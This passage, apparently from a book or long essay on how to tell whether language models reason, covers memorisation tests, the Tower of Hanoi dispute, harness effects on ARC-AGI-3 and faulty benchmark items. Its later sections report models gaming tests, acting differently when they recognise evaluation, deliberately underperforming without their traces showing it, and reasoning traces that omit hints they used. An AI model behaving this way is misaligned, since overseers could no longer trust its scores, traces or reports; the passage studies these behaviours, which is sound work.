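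As Llama 3 8B's training continued, its memorisation score rose, but it failed on the changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. Both can happen because the score is a fraction of all the puzzles, while the share is a fraction of only those solved. For example, a model might at first solve 40 puzzles out of 100 and fail on the changed versions of 30 of those 40. Later it might solve 95 and fail on the changed versions of 50. Its memorisation score would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, while the share of solved puzzles that it fails when they are changed would fall from 75 to 53 per cent. The model would have memorised more puzzles, but it would also have learned to solve more of them robustly, 45 rather than 10.

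Xie and colleagues conclude that the models developed reasoning skills alongside memorisation. By the working definition, transfer to puzzles of new sizes is fairly good evidence of some reasoning about them, although the models were still far from mastering them. A model that has memorised a test may therefore still be able to do the problems, and the examiner has to look at its answers to other questions to find out.

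If the score does not drop after the examiner changes the questions, she can rule out only the kind of memorisation that the change would have disrupted. Changing the numbers would expose a program that had stored the answers, but not one that had stored a template. A program that multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third would answer the question about Maya's eggs correctly whatever the numbers were. To expose it, the examiner would have to change the structure of the question, for instance by having Maya break one egg in each box.

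### Questions written after training

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to write the questions after the developers have finished training the system. GSM1k did this for school arithmetic. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research for which they had short proofs that they had never published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the project's second round the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees judged the solutions without knowing who had produced them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The best system solved six, according to Nature. A team at ETH Zurich built it, using a harness that checked and improved ChatGPT's answers.

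Such results can't come from stored copies of the proofs. But ten problems are a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from some range of problems, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. A new problem can also be an old one in a different form, because the people who write problems draw on textbooks and techniques that also appear in the training data. And the problems stop being new once the organisers publish the solutions, so testing the next generation of systems requires another set, and nobody can be sure that the two sets are equally difficult.

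### Combinations too numerous to have been seen

Another approach is to generate tasks by combining familiar elements in more ways than the training data could contain. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues started with 101 language skills and 100 topics. The examiner picks a topic and several skills at random and asks for a short text that uses them all. For example, the examiner might ask for a few sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an argument from statistics.

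There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills, and combining each with 100 topics gives 7.9 billion tasks. That is still few enough for a training set to contain an answer to every one. If each answer took 100 tokens, the full set would take 790 billion tokens, and developers now train models on many trillions. The argument against memorisation therefore depends on how rarely the skills occur together in ordinary text.

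Suppose the training data has 10¹³ tokens, or 10¹¹ passages of 100 tokens. Suppose also that each skill occurs in one passage in 100, the topic occurs in one in 1,000, and they all occur independently. The expected number of passages that combine a given topic with five given skills is then 10¹¹ × (1/100)⁵ × 1/1,000, or 0.01, so the training data would contain no example of about 99 per cent of such combinations. Yu and colleagues argued along these lines that GPT-4, which did reasonably well with five skills, must have been doing more than reproducing text it had seen.

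The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If each skill occurs in one passage in 20, the expected number of examples in the training data is about 31. Skills also don't occur independently, since people who write persuasively tend to use several rhetorical devices together. An examiner can compensate by asking for more skills. At a rate of one passage in 20, each additional skill divides the expected number by 20, so two more would reduce it from 31 to 0.08.

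The argument rules out only a stored copy of the whole answer. A model could still write one stock sentence for each skill and adapt it to the topic, so the examiner should allow fewer sentences than there are skills. Yu and colleagues also relied on language models to judge whether a text uses a skill, and those models can be wrong. Success shows that a model can combine what it has learned in ways it has probably never encountered. That is an important part of reasoning, but writing a short text with five rhetorical devices may require very little inference.

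### Unsolved problems

An examiner can avoid memorised answers most directly by asking questions that nobody has answered. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or liked, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website about Erdős's problems, picked those that seemed most interesting and difficult. Since there is no answer key, a system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the main run, each system had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

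GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in the fixed-budget run. It proved one conjecture in 16 hours for $247 and disproved another in 15 hours for $218. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the three additional problems goes back to 1931. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum. With *n* numbers chosen by doubling, the largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Others had found sets with the same property whose largest number was only about 0.22 times 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that the fraction could not be made as small as one liked. Astra showed that it could, and no training text contained that result because nobody had found it before.

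The repeated attempts are another reason to doubt that Astra was recalling anything. It settled two conjectures in the main run, proving one in all four of its attempts and disproving the other in all six. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the solutions to each conjecture contain three distinct arguments. A system reciting a stored proof would be more likely to produce the same one each time.

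They caution that a solution to an open problem need not contain significant new ideas, since a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. This matters a great deal for whether AI systems are original, but less for whether they reason. Choosing known methods and arranging them to fit an unsolved problem clearly involves taking steps that depend on the problem's structure.

The examiner also has to be sure that a problem is really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes an earlier claim by OpenAI researchers, where the model had only found an existing solution in the literature. Tao says this has happened several times with problems listed as open, and that many Erdős problems stayed open for decades because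 nobody seriously tried them. Bloom's selection reduces this risk, since mathematicians have worked hard on most of his 68 problems, but an obscure paper could still contain a solution he doesn't know about.

Astra's 66 failures in the main run are only weak evidence that it doesn't reason, since no mathematician had solved those problems either. A correct argument may also fail because the system can't put it into Lean within the budget. One earlier proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The benchmark can therefore give strong evidence that a system reasons about some hard problems, but it can't show that a system doesn't reason. Two successes also don't show how a system would do on ordinary problems.

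Unsolved problems also run out. As of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Later models may train on those proofs. Examiners can leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ended, but each model then faces a shorter and probably harder test.

The most famous open problem solved so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a day later. Stored answers cannot explain this result. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted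 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond the mathematics he had mastered. Astra's two solutions in the fixed-budget run are much less famous, but they are easier to credit to the system alone because nobody steered it.

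## Why scores mislead: test conditions, faulty items and systems that notice the test

Leaked questions can make a system look more capable than it is, and poor test conditions can make it look less capable. If a pupil with a sore throat says nothing in an oral French exam, nobody concludes that she has forgotten her French, because people know that a sore throat can make it hard to speak. They know much less about what might keep a language model from showing what it can do.

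When a machine fails where a person succeeds, it may lack the ability, or a superficial feature of the test may have hidden it. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone therefore calls for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. One of his cases concerns images that look like static to people but that a computer program confidently labels as objects. The program had to pick from a fixed list of labels, a restriction people don't normally face. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had people choose among such labels too, the participants tended to pick the same one as the program.

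In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways of judging machines unfairly by human standards. An examiner may dismiss a model's success because it used a method that people don't use. She may also overlook something that stops a competent model from succeeding, such as a limit on its output or an extra demand that people hardly notice. For example, asking a model "Is this sentence grammatical?" tests its ability to talk about grammar as well as its grasp of grammar. A model that answers badly may still give grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones.

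Keller and Eisenmann review a case in which researchers found a hidden demand of this sort. In a standard test of whether a child or a model can track other people's beliefs, a woman finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate". It may have memorised the answer to the original puzzle, but many of the errors disappeared when other researchers spelled out what a transparent bag implies. This suggests that the models had more trouble working out that the woman could see the popcorn than working out what she would believe. The evidence is imperfect, because telling a model that she can see the popcorn gives away much of the answer.

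It is easy to blame an AI system's failure on the test conditions, so that explanation needs to be tested too. The examiner has to identify the condition she suspects, change it and see whether the score rises. Researchers did this several times in a dispute that began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted problems they could make harder without changing the rules, and they worried that the standard mathematics tests were already in models' training data. So they chose four puzzles and wrote simulators to check every move.

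In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row with one gap have to change sides, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there. In Blocks World, the solver has to rearrange stacked blocks.

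The researchers mainly compared models that write a reasoning trace with closely related models that don't, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models without a trace did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, while the trace helped on medium ones. Both kinds scored close to zero beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

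Two other findings suggested that the collapse reflected more than ordinary difficulty. The traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The collapse also came at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the solution method and a model only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop generalisable problem-solving abilities.

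### Impossible crossings and long lists

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which he credits to Claude Opus. His clearest objection is that some of the river crossings had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs can't get across in a boat for three. The original tests included such cases and gave every model zero on them, so a model that correctly said the crossing was impossible would have failed.

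Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases, but they reply that the models mostly collapsed much earlier, at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. This is a good reply for the models they tested, since 11 moves fit easily within any model's output limit, but it doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

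The second result is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, two complete pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets 100 pairs over in 197 trips without separating any actor from his agent. The model had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of moves was a poor guide to how hard a crossing was.

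Lawsen objected that the models ran out of room to write out their Tower of Hanoi solutions. He estimates ten tokens per move, which comes to about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen, over the limit of 64,000. But the models' accuracy collapsed at well under thirteen disks, as Lawsen acknowledges after correcting an earlier calculation. He suggests that they stopped by choice, and cites a rerun in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

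Choosing to stop would explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first hundred or so of 1,023 with ten disks.

Lawsen also notes that small errors add up. A model that slipped once in 1,000 moves would finish five disks 97 per cent of the time, eight disks 77 per cent, ten disks 36 per cent and twelve disks 2 per cent, which would look rather like a collapse of reasoning on a graph. But a steady slip rate can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves for five disks, and a model with one slip in 1,000 would go wrong in the first 40 moves of a larger puzzle only about 4 per cent of the time. The models must have been doing something worse on the larger puzzle from early on. The random choice of tokens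 wasn't to blame either. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always take its most probable token, it collapsed at eight disks, but it still solved 18 per cent of those puzzles with random choice.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves directly. They nearly always got it right, though he says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models could produce the method, but it is weak evidence that they worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues make the same point, and compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration.

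They can also reasonably argue that a model can apply the method and still fail, since the models did no better when given the method. By this stage the two sides were arguing about different abilities, finding a procedure and carrying it out for hundreds of steps without a mistake. Firestone's advice would be to ask how well people would do under the same limits. Few people could write out 1,023 moves correctly without disks, a diagram or a chance to check their work.

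### Playing one move at a time

If a long answer was the obstacle, models should do better when they can give the answer in short pieces. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without making progress. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model see the result of each move in a simulated puzzle before making the next, and this didn't delay the collapse either.

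Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, nevertheless completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used fairly small models that write no long reasoning trace. Their software asked for one move per call and gave the model only the information needed for that move. It discarded replies with warning signs, such as a wrong format, and kept asking until one move led every other by *k* votes.

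Voting is powerful if the right move is the most likely one. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p* and all the wrong replies agree on one alternative. The right move then wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 99 per cent, using a single reply per move would give practically no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a perfect million-move run to about 34 per cent, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99 per cent.

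The method depends on *p* being above one half at every step. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time at some position, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its chance of being right there to 23 per cent, and a larger lead reduces it further. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such positions in Checker Jumping. They gave newer models the solution strategy and had them make one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi, with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8 per cent of the time at any step. In Checker Jumping it made almost no errors at most steps, but with twelve or more pieces a side it was wrong more than half the time at a few of them. GPT-5.2 had the same problem at fifteen a side, and different models failed at largely different positions.

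Splitting the puzzle into single moves removed some errors but made others impossible to correct. When the next move was in doubt, Pushkin and Abbé had the model work out eight moves at once, so that it could notice if a bad move led nowhere. They combined these longer attempts by voting. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with thirteen pieces a side, which take 195 moves. Working out one move at a time, with voting, had failed beyond eleven pieces a side.

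These re-runs leave both sides partly right. The collapse was real for these models under these conditions, and a few unsolvable crossings don't explain it. But the same sort of model solved a vastly longer puzzle when software divided up the work, so the collapse didn't show that the individual moves were beyond it. On the working definition, the original failures count against the claim that those models reasoned about large puzzles on their own, because the steps that worked for five disks did not carry over to eight, but they don't show that the models couldn't reason about small puzzles. Meyerson's success was the joint result of a model and a program that stored the position, split up the task and counted the votes.

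### One model with two scores

A harness can greatly change a system's score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules by acting. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000.

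The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between requests. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to write. This is like an exam in which a pupil's rough paper is taken away after every line and she keeps only a summary. The adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

The model's settings mattered less than the harness. Astra can be set to spend more or less effort on reasoning before it acts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness with effort at the maximum. Where Astra found a solution in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens in the adapter.

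OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open mathematical problems. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

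Astra's two scores measure different things, so neither is the true one. An examiner comparing two models needs to use the same harness for both. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, but The Next Web, which had done so itself, later pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, still about eight times Sol's score. To find out the most a model can do, the examiner should use the harness that serves it best, as long as the harness doesn't supply the answers. Letting a model keep its own earlier reasoning seems to meet that condition. Astra could therefore do better than 62.7 per cent, and anyone who had seen only that score would have blamed the model for a shortfall caused by the harness.

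OpenAI's announcement that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is a claim about Astra in the adapter. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires that the model reliably succeed under some background conditions. The definition allows OpenAI's claim, provided that the claim states those conditions.

### Errors in the questions and in the marking

Even with a suitable harness, a system can lose marks for right answers when the test is faulty. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems that the expert mathematicians who checked them had missed. The corrected set has 338 problems, 295 of them in the three easier tiers. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

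If every right answer to a fraction *f* of the questions is marked wrong, a perfect system scores 1 − *f*, or 70 per cent when *f* is 30 per cent. Two systems that would score 95 and 85 per cent on sound questions would then score 66.5 and 59.5, so the gap between them would shrink from 10 points to 7. As with SWE-bench Verified, successes on the faulty questions would suggest a leak. Real faults are more varied, and some tests accept wrong solutions, so nobody can correct a published score just by dividing it by 0.7.

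Faulty questions matter more as systems improve. If five questions on a 100-question test are faulty, a system that gets 60 per cent of the sound ones right loses 38 marks through its own mistakes and five through the faults. At 99 per cent, it loses about one mark through its own mistakes and still loses five through the faults, so faulty questions account for more than 80 per cent of its apparent failures. Anyone arguing from the failures of a very good system should therefore first check by hand the questions it failed.

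Marking can also go wrong when the question is sound. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". Some models pass a task by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the work. In METR's June 2026 figures, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours if such attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

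One of these figures is about 25 times the other. More tasks would not settle which is right, because the disagreement is about what counts as doing a task. Counting the attempts as failures seems more appropriate for a claim about reasoning, but a model that found a way around a task might also have been able to do it properly, and a score of zero doesn't show whether it could.

### Systems that notice the test

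All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. A system that can detect a test might behave differently, and detecting one does not require self-awareness. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test, and the cars polluted far more on the road than in the test. Researchers call the corresponding ability in language models test awareness or evaluation awareness.

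For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task than on ordinary chats.

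The models date from 2025, and current ones may well be better at telling a test from real use. The experiment also asked the models directly, and a model that can tell the difference when asked might not think about it unprompted, or act on it.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from the user, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied whether the models recognised a test, those that did acted covertly less often. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, in which case the rate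 in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4 per cent.

That study concerns conduct rather than reasoning. Recognising a test could raise a system's reasoning score if the system then works more carefully, or lower it if the system treats a plain question as a trick. Suppose a system answers 90 per cent of questions correctly when it takes them for a test and 60 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises 80 per cent of test questions and mistakes 10 per cent of ordinary ones for a test, it will score 84 per cent in the test and 63 per cent in use. A test of 10,000 questions would give a very precise estimate of the first figure but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the second.

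Shieber's argument from a random sample fails here even if the examiner draws the questions perfectly, because the sample covers the questions but not the circumstances in which people ask them. A benchmark such as FrontierMath is easy to recognize as a test, since the prompt explains how to submit an answer. The score then supports a claim about what the system does when it can detect that it is being tested. That may be enough to conclude that it can solve such problems, but not that it will solve them in ordinary use. To support the second conclusion, an examiner could mark a random sample of answers that the system had already given to real users.

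### What a failure can show

A system that notices a test might also perform below its ability because of its training, an instruction or something else in the situation. If it imitates inability well enough, no test can distinguish the imitation from real inability. Mahran (2026) derives this limit in *What Lies Beyond Perception* from an argument about what a system can distinguish.

Suppose a machine reads only the first three digits of any number. It can't tell 1,234 from 1,235, so it gives the same answer when asked to add 1 to each. Since the correct answers differ, at least one of its answers must be wrong. A second machine reads all four digits. It can get both sums right, but it can also ignore the last digit and answer as the first machine does. If a machine gets both sums right, the examiner can conclude, leaving aside luck, that it distinguishes the two numbers. If it gives the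 same answer to both, it could be either machine.

Mahran states this in general terms. Each system partitions all possible inputs into classes whose members it can't tell apart, so its output can depend only on an input's class. A system can always behave as if its classes were coarser, by treating several as one, but it can't behave as if they were finer.

The examiner has a partition too, since she can't see some differences. Mahran imagines an "echo test", in which she sends an input and accepts any reply she can't distinguish from the input. A system that passes on every input makes every distinction she makes, and perhaps many more. He proves that no other test she can mark would tell her more about what the system can distinguish, so learning more would take a more discerning examiner rather than better questions.

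The result is narrower than the claim that tests can show what a system can do but never what it can't. A program that can only copy its input passes the echo test. A system must distinguish two problems to solve both, but distinguishing them isn't enough, so passing doesn't show that it can solve them. The test also has to cover every input, which a finite set of tests rarely does.

Failure shows a missing distinction only if the system is what Mahran calls cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever its partition allows. To be cooperative, a system must both try to pass and know what the examiner will accept. A programmer may do his best and still fail a hidden test because nobody told him what to call a function, and his failure is weak evidence about his programming ability. A claim that a system can't do something therefore depends partly on an assumption about how it took the test.

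Mahran proves what a test can't rule out but doesn't show how likely those possibilities are, so failures are still evidence. Before a test, the probability that a system is competent must equal the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. If a pass would raise the probability, a failure must lower it.

The same rule is also a problem for people who want to count only the failures. Some critics say that good behaviour is no evidence that a machine has a cognitive ability unless theory gives a reason to expect it, because people see minds too readily, even in Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, argues that this principle, stated exactly, has the absurd consequence that failing a task would be evidence that the machine has the very feature that theory demands.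 A cruder version, in which failures count against a machine and passes count for nothing, directly contradicts the rule about averages.

Passes and failures can still differ greatly in strength as evidence. Suppose an examiner thinks a system is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and an incompetent system would pass only once in 1,000 tests. In a good harness, where a competent system passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability of competence to 99.9 per cent and a failure lowers it to about 5 per cent. In a poor harness, where a competent system passes only 40 per cent of the time, a pass still raises the probability to 99.8 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 38 per cent. If the harness caused the failure, it will probably cause the next ten as well, so the examiner would learn very little from repeating the test in the same harness.

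## Evidence beyond answers: reasoning traces and internal mechanisms

A teacher who can't tell how a pupil got her answers may ask her to write out her working. A pupil who writes only "95" under 36 + 59 might have added the numbers, guessed, or copied from a neighbour. If she also writes that 6 and 9 make 15 and that she carried the 1, she almost certainly didn't guess, though she might still have copied.

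A reasoning trace gives an examiner similar extra evidence about a language model. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, but it will hardly ever write ten valid steps by luck. The steps may also show that a right answer came from two errors that cancelled out.

But a trace is still output, so many rival explanations of a right answer apply to it too. Benchmarks often come with worked solutions, and a model that has memorised one can reproduce the steps as easily as the answer. Even new and valid steps show only that the answer is right, not that the model used them to reach it. This hardly matters for a proof of an open conjecture, because a computer can check the proof wherever it came from. But a trace can support a claim about how the model got its answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what led to the answer.

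A reasoning trace is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written after the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so later steps can depend on earlier ones. But the trace can have no effect on the answer, or omit something the answer depends on.

### Hints missing from the trace

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The six types of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the option and an answer hidden in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's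 traces mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1's in 39 per cent.

The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Rewarding a model for right answers made its traces more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of their traces.

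Someone who read only these traces would often have thought a model had worked out an answer that it took from the hint, much as crowds in Berlin thought the horse Clever Hans could do arithmetic. These findings are less worrying for long traces on hard problems. A model can follow a hint without writing anything, but if it has to write down intermediate results to solve a problem, at least some of them must appear in the trace.

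### When the words do no work

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning traces with its internal activity, and reports that some traces described calculations for which there was no other evidence. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the trace was faithful, because the model internally computed the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the trace described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one in the model's internal activity. If the prompt suggested a final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. In one case the suggested answer was 4 and the last step was to multiply by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

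Some reasoning traces help models answer correctly even though their content is irrelevant. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small models to write rows of dots before answering, and the models solved problems they couldn't solve when answering immediately. Each extra token gives a model another round of computation, whatever the token is. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on problems paired with traces from other problems. These models did about as well as models trained on the correct traces, and sometimes better. Both studies used specially trained models, so they show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial systems.

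An examiner can test whether a model uses its trace by changing a step and letting the model continue. If she changes a 14 to a 15 and the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that number. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made such changes and found that the effect varied widely from task to task. So an examiner who finds that a model uses its trace on one kind of question can't assume that it does on another.

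Traces may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its traces is less likely to detect what it is doing. The company's more detailed report calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra can control the content of its traces better than Sol could, and its traces are less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without its trace revealing this. So when a model fails a test, a trace that looks like an honest attempt doesn't prove that the model was unable to pass.

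OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. It says its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But it concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning traces.

Part of the concern is about Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can compute more before it writes anything (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 even with its reasoning effort set to none, and someone who wants to know how it chose its moves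 would have to examine its internal mechanisms.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, which contain small units called neurons. A researcher with access to the model can record how active each neuron is for any input. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. Researchers can also change the activity and see whether the output changes as they predicted, which is better evidence than a correlation. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

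Addition is a good test case because it is simple and people know several ways to do it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps, Anthropic found two paths working in parallel. One used features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

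The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. If the model had written out the carrying before it answered, it might have used those steps.

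An inaccurate explanation doesn't show that no reasoning took place. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that contained no written sums. In a list of references, for example, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, but a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped, because the model was never given that sum. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead.

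### A bag of heuristics or a set of clocks

In an earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a less favourable account of how models do addition. They examined four open models, including two versions of Llama 3. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, but replaced one component's activity with its activity on 21 + 17. If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component mattered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the components identified this way accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it had answered correctly.

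Many of the important neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range a more likely answer. If another neuron made answers ending in 8 more likely, the two together would raise 158, 168 and 178 the most, and a few more such neurons could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics", a collection of unrelated rules of thumb, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

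Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly mechanism in a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and turned 14 into February. It used the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

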